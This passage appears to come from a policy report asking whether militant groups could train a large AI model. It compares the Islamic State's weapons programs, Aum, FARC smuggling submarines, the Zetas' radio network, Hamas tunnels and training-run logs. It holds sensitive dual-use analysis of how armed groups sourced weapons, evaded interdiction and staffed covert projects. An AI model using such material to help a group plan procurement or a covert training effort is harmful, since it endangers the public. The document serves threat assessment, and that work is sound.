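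The chemical program relied more heavily on scientists and captured laboratories. When the Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, it seized the city's university along with its equipment and chemical stores, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq. Research teams also worked in the city of Hawija and in rural Anbar province.

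Hundreds of people worked in the program. The group advertised for scientists and technicians and attracted recruits from countries including the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. But UNITAD's head told the Security Council that the weapons were improved by "small teams" of qualified experts, some of them from abroad, according to Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021). The program's total staff is therefore weak evidence of how many members could do research.

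According to UNITAD, the program developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into usable weapons. At an earlier briefing, UNITAD's investigators had named three. They attributed at least 13 chemical attacks in Iraq to the group and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. In the best-documented attack, on the town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, the group fired at least 27 rockets containing mustard gas. Two children died, and thousands of residents sought treatment.

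UNITAD's investigators called the Islamic State's chemical program the most sophisticated that any group outside a government had developed. They were right about its organization and its ability to put chemicals into rockets. No such group had previously put a banned chemical warfare agent into rockets. Its chemistry was less impressive. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), which compares the group with Aum, describes its mustard gas as impure and notes that inspectors found the formula crude. Aum's sarin was harder to produce than the Islamic State's mustard gas.

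The program continued after the death of at least one leading specialist. Abu Malik had worked on chemical weapons for Saddam Hussein's government before he joined the jihadists, and a coalition airstrike killed him in January 2015. The attack on Taza Khurmatu came more than a year later. The Islamic State evidently had other people who could continue his work, though perhaps not at his level. Al-Qaeda's biological project, by contrast, ended when Yazid Sufaat fled.

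The group tried hard to keep such people. Adam Szubin, a senior US Treasury official quoted by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, had "no doubt" that the group was still paying its chemical engineers and advanced weapons staff.

### Specialists and suppliers from abroad

Personal connections seem to have brought in some of the scarcest specialists. The Combating Terrorism Center found only three Bangladeshis in more than 4,500 records of foreign fighters, yet Bangladesh was the only foreign country with two people in the small set of drone documents. This could be a coincidence, but one of the drone program's main buyers was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi businessman who ran technology companies in Britain. His older brother helped him, and friends and relatives worked in their companies. The Islamic State also asked engineers and scientists for advice in online chat channels, so it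 could use some expertise without persuading anyone to move to Syria.

Sujan and his brother used front companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. They and the group's other known buyers bought drones and parts from at least 16 sellers in at least seven countries. Rassler found no overlap between the brothers' known suppliers and those that sold a separate sample of captured drones, so the group may have had several independent supply networks.

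That would help explain why the purchases were hard to stop. An American drone strike killed Sujan in Syria in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested some of his associates within days. His brother set up new companies and allegedly kept sending equipment for almost two years, until Spanish police arrested him in September 2017.

The arms factories needed foreign goods in much larger quantities. Investigators traced items to more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that had made or distributed them (Conflict Armament Research, *Red flags and choke points*, 2020). Some items reached the battlefield only six months after leaving a factory in Europe or Asia. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew who the final customer was. Buying identical materials in bulk also helped the factories make weapons that behaved consistently.

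These supply lines were vulnerable because seemingly unrelated goods passed through a few family businesses near border crossings in southern Turkey. Several of these businesses bought things that had nothing to do with their ordinary trade. Conflict Armament Research thinks the authorities might have interrupted large shipments if they had noticed this pattern in time.

The group also benefited from Turkey's tolerance. Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, argues in DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020) that Turkey did little at first because the Islamic State was not attacking it and was fighting the Kurds, whom Turkey also opposed. He says this changed around 2015. The group relied on supplies from outside its territory until at least 2016, so closing the border earlier could have seriously disrupted its factories without bombing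 them.

### Two projects that needed new engineering

The Islamic State also tried to build things it could not buy, including a large, fast drone with a jet engine. A buyer obtained plans for an engine in 2015, and in 2017 a bomb-disposal team found a complete engine in a Mosul hospital where the group had made and stored weapons. Its condition suggested that technicians had tried to start it and failed. Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that the group ever flew such an aircraft.

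The other project, which involved software, was a system of cameras that would detect and follow objects in the sky. In 2015 one of the group's weapon designers used a British front company to hire firms in North America and Asia to help build it. Investigators think he may have wanted it for an automatic anti-aircraft weapon. Some suppliers became suspicious and ended their contracts, and there is no evidence that anyone completed the system.

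Computer vision is a branch of AI, so this may be the closest the Islamic State came to an AI project of its own. The designer went to outside companies for the software even though the group had more than 1,000 people making weapons, so probably few members could have written it. Outsiders can provide the missing skills, but they can also leave if they find out whom they are working for, and a long project gives them more time to do so.

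Two failures are a small sample, and other attempts may have left no trace. The group was also fighting for its survival by the time it tested the engine, if it tested it at all. Still, when it succeeded, it had either copied weapons that armies already used or made small changes to products that companies already sold.

### The comparison with Aum

A group that governed cities might be expected to have far better conditions for making weapons than a religious movement in Japan. Lucey finds less difference than that. His study rates both groups on six factors that might help a chemical weapons program:

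| Factor | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | Yes | Yes |
| Technical experts | Yes | Yes |
| Funding | Yes | Yes |
| Production facilities | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Support from leaders | Yes | Somewhat |
| Ability to change its approach to technology | No | Yes |

It is reasonable to rate Aum and the Islamic State equally on safe haven, even though Aum held only some private land. Japanese police largely left its compounds alone until 1995, whereas the Islamic State had much more space but worked under air attack for most of the period. Aum's compounds may have been better for a scientist who needed a quiet laboratory.

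The rating for leadership now looks wrong. UNITAD's investigators reported in 2023, two years after the study, that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had authorized the use of chemical weapons, approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them, and personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu. A separate international investigation, summarized by IDSA (2024), an Indian defense institute, traced an attack on the Syrian town of Marea to orders from the group's highest leaders. Al-Baghdadi seems to have supported the program as firmly as Asahara supported Aum's, but al-Baghdadi left the technical work to a committee, while Asahara interfered with it on impulse.

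That leaves adaptability as the only clear difference. Lucey suggests that it may matter more than a safe haven, because a flexible group can switch to a simpler weapon when a difficult one fails. The Islamic State did settle for cruder chemicals than Aum's and used them more often. But the study compares only two groups, both of which succeeded in making chemical weapons, so it cannot show which factors separate success from failure. Adaptability also let the Islamic State avoid the hardest work. A group that wanted to train a large model from scratch could not avoid that work, although it could settle for a smaller model.

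### The dilemma of territory

Holding territory helped the Islamic State run these programs, but it also drew the enemies who destroyed them. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argued in a 2016 article for the Combating Terrorism Center that the group's decline was predictable once its first advance stalled. It was fighting Iraq, the Syrian government and the Kurds at the same time, and its economy was too small for such a war.

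Shapiro's rough estimate is that the Islamic State would have had $900 million to $3 billion a year to fight with. This assumes that its territory kept its prewar output and that the group spent as large a share of that output on the military as other countries at war. Iraq alone spent $9.5 billion on defense in 2014. Any expensive project would therefore have taken money from the defense of the territory that funded it. Captured equipment helped only temporarily, because it came without spare parts or people who knew how to maintain it.

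The Islamic State's mortar factories were still delivering weapons in October 2016, more than two years after American airstrikes in Iraq began. Many were small, and they were spread over a wide area, so losing one would have stopped only part of the work. Oil facilities were easier targets because they were large and could not be moved. Even setting aside how visible it would be, a cluster of 2,000 chips would be more like an oil facility, because the chips normally have to be in one place.

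Ground troops ended the production that airstrikes had failed to stop. When the Iraqi army retook a district, the group lost all its foundries, laboratories and stocks there at once, and investigators could go in and read the production forms. To train a model in Mosul, the group would first have had to import the chips, build the site and assemble a team, and it could not have known in 2014 how long it would hold the city.

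The Islamic State's buyers were harder to eliminate than its factories, but any who remained had no factories left to supply. Conflict Armament Research says the supply chains it traced did not depend on holding territory, and it warned in 2020 that surviving cells could use similar ones. That same year, terrorism researcher Jassim Mohamad told DW that most of the old network was gone and that the group probably no longer had any advanced weapons technology, because such work needs stable surroundings.

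## Which other armed groups have completed complex engineering projects?

Armed groups have built smuggling submarines, a radio network that covered most of Mexico, and hundreds of miles of tunnels under Gaza. A comparison limited to Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State would make armed groups look less capable than they are. Some of the groups' engineering projects cost more than a small training run. The main difference is that they produced something useful sooner than training a large model would.

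### Six case studies from 2016

The main comparison of such projects is *Designing Danger*, a collection edited by Ackerman at START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, funded it. START lists six cases: the Provisional IRA's mortars, Aum's chemical and nuclear programs, the submarines of the Colombian insurgent group FARC, the radio network of the Mexican cartel Los Zetas, Hamas's tunnels into Israel, and the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to other countries.

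"Complex engineering" here evidently covers everything from tunnels to nuclear equipment. Most of the six cases are well-known successes, so they can't show how often armed groups fail. The Zetas and the Khan network were also in business for money, so they aren't militant groups in the usual sense. They are still useful cases because a cartel's engineers have to hide from the authorities just as an insurgency's do.

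Ackerman (2016) concludes that at least some groups are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", though success is not guaranteed. The IRA, the FARC and the Zetas arguably all started their projects after their circumstances changed, when their existing equipment was no longer adequate and they could not get what they needed from anyone else.

Open weights largely remove this motive for training an AI model, but some groups might acquire it if developers stopped publishing them.

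START also lists five traits that may make a group more likely to try such a project and succeed. Such a group takes risks, commits substantial resources for a long time, has a specialized research unit in a fairly safe place, persists after setbacks, and has or can easily get the necessary experts. Ackerman offers these as hypotheses for later research. Aum is a reason to be cautious about them, because it had all five traits to some degree and most of its weapons projects still failed.

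### Smuggling submarines in Colombia

The FARC fought Colombia's government for about half a century and paid for the war partly with cocaine. Speedboats carried much of the cocaine north until better radar and more patrols began to catch them. Smugglers then built vessels that traveled very low in the water or underwater. In a case study of the FARC, Jacome (2016) describes two decades of step-by-step development, in which builders adapted each design to improvements in detection.

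*Narco-Submarines*, a study by Ramirez and Bunker for the US Army, divides the development of these vessels into stages. The first known vessel, which Colombian authorities seized in 1993, was slow and easy to see from the air. Builders experimented with very different designs until about 2004, made a series of similar vessels in 2005 and 2006, and had largely settled on standard designs by 2007. Development took about 14 years, but any vessel that worked could carry cocaine immediately.

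Most of the vessels that authorities have seized could not dive. Ramirez and Bunker estimate that such a vessel cost $750,000 to $1 million to build and could carry up to 10 tons of cocaine, worth about $200 million wholesale. Diálogo Américas, a US military magazine, gives a range of $500,000 to $1 million in its report on an unfinished vessel that Colombian forces attributed to the FARC. Colombian officials thought one true submarine had taken several months and about $4 million to build, according to The World's *Smuggling drugs in submarines* (2011).

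Each site probably had a small workforce. The camp beside a submarine yard in Ecuador appeared to house about fifty people, according to StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2011), though they may have had no connection with the FARC.

With cargoes this valuable, smugglers could afford to lose many vessels. By June 2012 a US task force had documented 214 trips and disrupted 45 of them, about one in five. American officials believed crews usually sank the vessel after one delivery anyway.

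The FARC deserves only part of the credit. The Medellín cartel began considering such vessels in the early 1990s, and Ramirez and Bunker name the FARC as one of several organizations that later built them. The simpler vessels undoubtedly worked, but Ramirez and Bunker found no clear evidence that anyone had successfully operated a fully submersible submarine. Jacome, however, credits the FARC with submarines that could carry more than 10 tons and make repeated trips. The lack of evidence does not settle the matter, because a submarine that worked well would be the hardest to find.

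START attributes the FARC's success to its money, people, influence, safe havens and culture of learning. Other groups could acquire the same skills. According to Stryker's *Narcosubmarines*, the FARC made peace with the government in 2016, and in July 2017 the Colombian military seized a submarine built by the ELN, a rival insurgency.

### A cartel's private radio network

The Zetas began as the armed wing of Mexico's Gulf Cartel, which recruited them largely from the army and police. Around 2004 they started building a radio network in the border city of Matamoros, at first to watch the police and rival gangs. By 2008 the network operated in most Mexican states. Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico* estimates that it cost tens of millions of dollars, which one large cocaine shipment would have covered.

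José Luis Del Toro Estrada, who ran a small radio shop in McAllen, Texas, probably oversaw the project. Nobody has established whether he had formal engineering training. He employed a team of specialists to program equipment and research new technology. Local bosses helped pay for the equipment in their own areas and benefited from it. The equipment was commercially available, as was the software he used to manage thousands of handsets remotely.

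American agents arrested him in 2008, but the network survived. Mexican forces raided it in 2011, seizing 167 antennas and nearly 3,000 radios and phones in one operation across four states. The Zetas put up new towers when the soldiers left.

The Zetas may have forced captured engineers to help them. In June 2009 gunmen took nine technicians of the telephone company Nextel from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo, and at least 27 other engineers and specialists disappeared in the following years. Popular Science describes forced labor as a possibility, but Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reports that the Zetas got some of their expertise by kidnapping.

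Halverson (2016), in *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development*, notes that the network lasted six years despite opposition from the government and rival cartels, and takes this as evidence of how freely the Zetas operated. But the government may have left the network running in order to listen to it. A security analyst told Public Radio Tulsa that Mexican and American agencies were certainly listening, and must have decided by 2011 that disrupting the network was more useful than eavesdropping on it. Mexican officials thought the system was less unified than American accounts suggest.

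Even so, this is the strongest evidence of the three cases that armed groups can run large technical systems. The network cost more than the small training run, and possibly as much as all the computing for developing one model. The Zetas kept it working across many sites for years, even after losing the man who built it. But they bought mature technology, so their engineers had little research to do.

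### Tunnels under Gaza

Smugglers had been digging tunnels between Gaza and Egypt since the 1980s, before Hamas took over Gaza in 2007. To build tunnels into Israel, Hamas used the expertise of families in the border city of Rafah who specialized in tunneling, according to CARNET's *Tunnel warfare in the Gaza Strip*. The head of Hamas's military wing, Mohammed Deif, reportedly directed the program. Hamas also taxed the goods that came through the smuggling tunnels, and BICOM, a British organization that promotes understanding of Israel, describes these taxes as a major source of Hamas's revenue.

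By August 2014, Israel said it had found and destroyed more than 30 tunnels from Gaza into its territory (Watkins and James 2016, case study on Hamas). The Israeli military estimated that about three dozen such tunnels had cost $30 million to $90 million, or roughly $1 million to $3 million each. Israel had reason to emphasize Hamas's spending on war. Nobody outside Hamas knows how many people dug the tunnels.

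The tunnels greatly affected the 2014 war. After Hamas fighters came out of one near an Israeli farming community, Israel expanded its campaign into a ground offensive with 70,000 soldiers. A retired Israeli general explained in *Inside the labyrinth* (2014) that aircraft could not destroy the tunnels.

Hamas could also lose many tunnels and still use the rest. In October 2025, after two years of a far larger war, Israel's defense minister said that about 60 percent of Gaza's tunnels remained. A computing cluster would be much less durable. Hamas could dig tunnels with cheap labor and little electricity, but thousands of chips need a steady power supply. Gaza had severe power shortages even before the war.

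### What Iran supplied to Hezbollah and the Houthis

Hezbollah and the Houthis have more advanced weapons than any of these groups, but much of the engineering was Iran's.

Hezbollah first flew a drone over Israel in 2004, using one from Iran. In 2012 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said that Iran had made the parts of another drone and that Hezbollah had assembled it in Lebanon. By 2022 he was saying that the group made drones itself and could convert its rockets into precision missiles with help from Iranian experts. Nasrallah wanted to deter Israel, so he may have exaggerated. But in June 2025 Israel bombed buildings in southern Beirut that it said contained underground drone workshops, which suggests that it took Hezbollah's production seriously. Israel also said that Iran was paying for the work.

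The Houthis captured much of the Yemeni army's arsenal when they took the capital in 2014. They assemble some drones and make simpler rockets themselves. But in 2017 Conflict Armament Research examined drones that the Houthis said they had developed and concluded that Iran had made them. In 2024 UN experts on Yemen reported that military specialists, and even people close to the Houthis, said the group could not develop and produce complex weapons without foreign support.

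In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted about 750 tons of Iranian weapons bound for the group, according to the US military. The shipment included missiles and hundreds of drone engines. Even after a decade of war and with a government's revenue, the Houthis still seem to depend on Iran for their most advanced weapons and many of the parts for simpler ones.

These programs are therefore poor evidence that either group could train a large model on its own, though they are better evidence of how much a sponsor can do. Iran spent years providing parts and instructors so that its allies could make drones. A government that wanted to give an ally a language model could copy the weights onto a disk, without teaching the ally how to train one.

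### Groups that became governments

A militant group that wins its war may no longer count as one in this report. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 and have governed Afghanistan since. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, once al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, controlled much of Idlib province for years and made its own drones there. In December 2024 it led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president the following month.

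Victory gave both groups a treasury, ministries, and territory where they control the police. They can hire foreigners openly and sign contracts with foreign companies where sanctions allow. Their ability to train a model should therefore be judged as that of a poor state, and the claim that any determined state can build a slightly older model may not hold for poor states. In September 2025 the Taliban cut off fiber-optic internet in several provinces, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. A government with those priorities is unlikely to build a good AI laboratory, even if it has the money.

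Still, a group's category can change during a long project. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham reached Damascus less than two weeks after starting its offensive, and few analysts had expected it to win. An estimate based on a group's present resources may be badly wrong a year later.

### How a training run differs

The successful projects had an obvious practical use, relied mostly on things the groups could buy or dig, and took place where the authorities were weak or tolerant. The groups either had experienced people nearby or could hire them, and Iran provided much of the expertise for Hezbollah and the Houthis. The groups also improved gradually. In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019) find that militant groups adapting consumer technology also do badly at first and make progress by trying again.

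Gradual improvement is easier when each attempt is cheap and a successful one is useful by itself.

| Project | Smallest useful part | Approximate cost | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian smuggling vessels | One vessel | $0.5 million to $1 million | A vessel and its cargo |
| Zetas' radio network | Radios and antennas for one city | A small share of tens of millions | Coverage in one area |
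| Hamas's tunnels into Israel | One tunnel | $1 million to $3 million | One tunnel |
| Small training run | A finished model | $7 million, plus experiments and salaries | Possibly most of the money |

The contrast is only partial, because a tunnel is also useless until it reaches the other side, and AI developers also learn gradually from small experimental models. But a militant group's small models would be worse than ones it could download for free. Its engineers would learn from building them, but its commanders would get nothing they could use and would have to keep funding the work for months based only on the engineers' assurances.

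Forced labor would also work less well for training an AI model than for building radio towers. Captors can tell within minutes whether a tower works, but a kidnapped AI researcher could secretly spoil the training data, and captors without similar expertise might not notice until they had spent the money.

Of these cases, the closest parallel to a training run is an unfinished submarine that police found near Bogotá in September 2000. Drug traffickers had tried to go straight to a vessel far larger than any they had built before, using a Russian design. Ramirez and Bunker put its construction cost at $10 million, or about $19 million in 2025 dollars, more than twice the cost of the small training run. Some criminals were evidently willing to risk that much on one untested machine when they expected an enormous profit. The smugglers who succeeded in the following years used smaller, cheaper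 vessels.

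## What makes technical work hard for militant groups, and does it apply to training a model?

Researchers who study covert weapons programs mostly blame failures on people and organization rather than on too little money or information. The main causes they cite are a lack of practical skill, the conflict between secrecy and control, leaders who punish bad news, a preference for loyal staff over skilled ones, and disruption by police or armies. All of these would affect a group trying to train a large AI model, but some would matter less than in a weapons laboratory, because beginners can practice cheaply on a computer and a failed experiment injures nobody. The group would still have to keep a skilled team together through a long and expensive project.

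### Why covert technical projects fail

The obstacle that has received the most attention is a lack of tacit knowledge, or practical skill. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits the researcher Kathleen Vogel with identifying the role of tacit knowledge in making biological weapons. When Adalja lectured on these weapons, audiences almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if the work was so easy, and he rarely had an answer that satisfied him.

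In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues that bioweapons programs rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she adds that skill belongs to teams as well as individuals. People who work together build up knowledge that none of them has in full, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the staff received extensive instructions but still needed five years to succeed, and scientists from the original institute had to come and work beside them. Aum's Seiichi Endo was working outside his own field and had no such help.

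Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders of militant groups have to supervise their members because they cannot trust them to follow orders or spend money honestly. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, he asks whether the tools leaders use for this create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Boing Boing (2013) summarizes a related article in which he describes leaders from the IRA to al-Qaeda keeping detailed records of pay, plans and spending. These records help a leader keep control, but they also mean that his capture can bring down the whole group. A leader who avoids this risk by keeping people apart loses the chance to catch mistakes. Al-Qaeda kept people apart in its biological project, and nobody near its main specialist could check his results.

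Fear makes the information that reaches a leader less reliable. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cite research on the failed nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic timetables. They also describe faked results in the Soviet biological program. Aum's insiders exaggerated their results too, but the government examples show that the problem isn't limited to cults. The Soviet Union still produced biological agents in huge quantities, so a rich state can tolerate some dishonest reporting, but a militant group with enough money for only one attempt is much less able to tolerate it.

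Secrecy also gives a leader reason to hire people he trusts over people who know the work, since one informer can end a project. Aum chose its weapons staff this way and ended up depending on one capable chemist. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others because it comes mostly from Aum. The Islamic State, which was less worried about informers while it ruled cities, openly advertised for scientists.

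Police and armies can destroy a project, but they often damage one without finding it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the prospect of an inspection has led covert programs to halt work, move equipment and destroy documents. Aum dismantled its facilities for this reason in 1990.

### What a beginner can learn from published work

Far more has been published about how to train a model than a weapons maker can find about weapons. In November 2026, researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six models with almost everything they had used to make them, including the training data, the code and the logs, as well as 380 copies of the models saved at different stages (K2 Team, *K2-Horizon*, 2026). The largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 24 billion at a time. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations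 before the final stages. That is slightly less than the small run described earlier, so a group planning a run of that size would have a nearly complete example to study.

Practice is also cheap. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports training a model with about a billion weights in 76 hours on four chips, for about $1,167. That excludes earlier experiments and failed launches, but many individuals could afford those too. The small run would cost about 6,000 times as much. A militant group's engineers could therefore train dozens of little models before asking for a large budget, and someone with an ordinary technology job could gain the same experience at work. Aum's chemists could not get comparable practice without handling dangerous materials.

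Training also gives quicker feedback than a weapons program. The software measures the model's error continually, and engineers can test a saved copy before the run finishes. Aum produced its supposed biological weapons in bulk without any such check.

Engineers can prepare data, write code and monitor a training run over the internet, so they could contribute without moving to a camp or a war zone. Remote work would have helped al-Qaeda, which had to bring its biologists to Afghanistan.

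### What the logs of large runs show

Published accounts of large training runs suggest that cheap practice is useful but does not prepare a team for everything. Meta's on-call engineers wrote the best-known account, a 114-page logbook for OPT-175B, the company's 2022 copy of GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company released the logbook partly to show how much human work the training took. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates that the run did useful work only 52 to 59 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for Meta's later Llama 3 run.

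Much of the OPT team's work was trial and error, so OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 evidently did not contain everything the engineers needed to know. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when training became unstable, the team tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. Resetting another part of the calculation fixed only some of the failures. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team also abandoned an early full-scale run after monitoring revealed major problems, and started a different one.

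A beginner in 2026 would avoid many of the OPT team's problems, because later researchers have published solutions. But larger or newer designs cause new ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in training Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights that the American company Arcee trained on 2,048 chips. The first few runs began normally, but then the model relied too heavily on some of its parts while others stopped contributing, and the model stopped improving. Arcee's team tried several targeted changes, but each helped only for a while. With little time left, the team made six changes at once and never found out which of them had solved the problem.

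A bug had set one of the six settings to zero, so it had no effect at first. The engineers noticed that certain values inside the model kept growing, and turned the setting on midway through the run. They had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because anything higher destabilized the training.

This episode supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Several of the six changes came from papers by other developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, so published work contained much of the solution. But Arcee's engineers had to recognize the fault, guess which published methods might help, and notice that one of them was not working. An inexperienced team would probably have taken longer, and Arcee was already short of time.

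Success with a small model also doesn't guarantee success with a larger one. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, which is run for the US government, completed two training runs of a model with 2 billion weights. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that their attempts at 80 billion weights failed within 14 steps with all three training methods they tried. One attempt used about 6,100 machine-hours. Foreman attributes the failures to a numerical problem that appeared at the larger size.

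The same pattern appears in *K2-Horizon*. Four of the six models trained smoothly. The largest had frequent trouble, and the team returned it to an earlier saved copy 40 times, not counting routine restarts from the latest one. At one point the automatic system restarted training from the same copy more than 40 times without getting past the fault, and training continued only after the run went back another 500 steps. The team had deliberately left it to an engineer to decide how far to go back when automatic restarts kept failing.

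Saved copies of the model make such failures much less expensive than they sound. The largest of the 40 rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or less than 1 percent of the main training. On the small run, that would waste about $65,000 of computing. An inexperienced team would probably need more attempts, but if it notices an instability promptly, it is unlikely to lose its whole budget.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

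Mistakes in training are most expensive when they don't stop the run. *GeoGalactica* (2024), an account of training a model for earth science, describes faulty machines that produced wrong results without reporting an error, and the team could not reproduce the strange behavior that followed. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) warns that if engineers miss one kind of sudden jump in error, the run will continue but the model will never reach a good result. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that parts of a model can stop working while one of the usual indicators still looks normal. Its developers found such faults early because they had built detailed monitoring, and their run had only one sudden jump in error.

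The effects of bad data can be just as hard to interpret. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early jumps in error to passages with very little variety, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. Duplicate documents in the same data made the error dip at regular intervals. A beginner might take the lower error as good news, whereas an experienced engineer would ask why it fell. Choosing data also takes judgment before a run begins. The OPT team left out parts of a popular public collection because those parts had made smaller models less stable.

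Fear within the group would make these faults more likely to go uncorrected. A militant leader could check a finished model more easily than Asahara could check a biological agent, since he could ask it questions and compare it with a model he had downloaded. But he could not easily judge a half-trained model, and his engineers could cheat. They might train it on the questions in a well-known test to raise its score, or download someone else's model, alter it slightly and claim to have trained it.

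Honesty would matter most when a run had to be abandoned. Meta's engineers could abandon a full-scale run because they had more computing time and no reason to fear for their lives. An engineer whose leader punishes failure might let a bad run continue and hope it recovers, using up the money needed for a second attempt.

### Keeping a team together for months

A small organization may have to stake much of its money on one model, as Arcee did. The company had about 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made*. It committed $20 million, about 40% of what it had raised, to a single 33-day run. That sum probably covered more than chips, since otherwise each chip would have cost about $12 an hour, six times the rent assumed for the small run. A militant group's leaders would have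 to accept a similar risk while commanders were asking for weapons and pay.

The run also involved more people than Arcee's small staff suggests. A second company, Prime Intellect, managed the chips and contributed engineers, and a third, DatologyAI, prepared the data. The technical report credits about 65 people across the three companies, though not all of them worked on the run full time. Arcee could contract with specialists for work it was not equipped to do alone. A militant group would have to hide its identity from such partners or manage without them.

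Someone has to be available throughout a long training run. Foreman describes training as something "you babysit for weeks", and some runs take much longer. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates that training a model with 40 billion weights would take about 215 days. Salamandra's developers had to resubmit the job by hand each time an error interrupted it.

Better software has reduced this burden. During the training of *BLOOM* (2022), a large model built by an international group of researchers, one or two chips failed each week, but reserve machines took over automatically with little disruption. At Argonne, a run stopped producing output one Friday evening. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced a machine and restarted the work without human help. Foreman's tools are public, so a militant group could use them. It would still need engineers who can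 diagnose unfamiliar faults, though AI agents may increasingly help with that.

A training team would be fairly small, so it would be easier to keep secret than a factory with hundreds of workers. But its members would need to share information freely. Someone investigating a jump in error may need to know what data the model saw that day, which machine failed overnight, and what a colleague changed in the code. The OPT team recorded the reasons for its changes so that later decisions had context. A militant group that kept such records would risk giving the police a description of the project. If it instead separated its engineers, as al-Qaeda separated its biologists, faults would be much harder to find.

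Choosing staff for loyalty would probably hurt a model-training project at least as much as it hurt Aum's weapons programs. Aum could make sarin with one good chemist and a few assistants, but copying an older model may take about 20 skilled people. A group that hires only trusted members would need unusually many AI engineers among them, though it could teach some members the skills if it were willing to wait.

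A police raid would do less damage to finished work than in a chemical plant, because a partly trained model can be saved and copied. According to Foreman, a saved copy of a model with 20 billion weights takes up 232 gigabytes. At the same ratio, a copy of the largest K2-Horizon model would take up about 4.4 terabytes and fit on one or two portable drives. A team that lost its chips could resume training from that copy if it found more. Arrests would be harder to recover from, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account the team would also lose knowledge that its remaining members only partly shared.

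### How good is the comparison?

The small number of cases is a serious limitation. Bleek considers Aum key evidence because there are so few other cases, but that is also a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence helps because it includes large government programs. Governments can pay for years of trial and error and don't have to hide from their own police, so if weak management and a lack of skill slowed them, a militant group should expect similar trouble. But her main cases are biological weapons programs, and biology may be especially difficult.

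A stronger objection is that a weapons laboratory may be a poor model for software. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that written laboratory instructions often fail in a new place because the water, equipment and local skills are different. Computer code is easier to move to a new place. Aum's own members failed at most of their weapons projects but later wrote satisfactory business software.

Code does need some adaptation to new hardware and software. The HobbyLM team could not get any training run to start with its first chip provider and never established exactly why. Sirovatka (2026), in *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, recalls that the Arcee team lost 10 percent of its speed when it upgraded a standard piece of software. But both teams got past their problems and finished their models, while the Soviet factory needed five years to get past its own. The objection is therefore largely right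 about tacit knowledge, which seems to be a smaller obstacle in AI than in biology, at least for people who can already program well. It is much weaker when applied to management, because a frightened engineer has as much reason to hide a failed training run as a frightened biologist has to hide a failed culture.

Groups can also learn from failure. Colombian smugglers improved their vessels over 14 years, and the Islamic State recorded the lessons of its drone flights. Persistence alone was not enough for Aum. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group, but it kept making the mistake of not testing first. An AI team would have the advantage of learning from other developers' failures, since so many publish them. It would still have to survive long enough to use those lessons and have enough money left for another attempt.

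Arcee is the best evidence that newcomers can learn quickly. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* describes how the company built its training team in six months. Arcee did not rely on published papers alone, since it trained two smaller models as steps toward Trinity Large. Its success makes it hard to argue that the skills are out of reach for a new organization. But Arcee recruited openly and worked with experienced partners, so its success is little evidence of how fast a group could acquire those skills in hiding.

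The table sets each barrier against the cases and gives a judgment of how far it applies to training a large model from scratch.

| Barrier | Evidence in the cases | How far it applies to training |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Aum's biological program failed under a scientist working outside his field | Partly: published work and cheap practice help, but large runs bring unfamiliar faults |
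| Secrecy against control | Al-Qaeda kept its specialists apart, so nobody could check their results | Partly: the team can be small and work remotely, but it has to share information freely |
| Leaders who punish bad news | Aum's insiders exaggerated their results | Less for the finished model, which a leader can test, but strongly for decisions to abandon a run |
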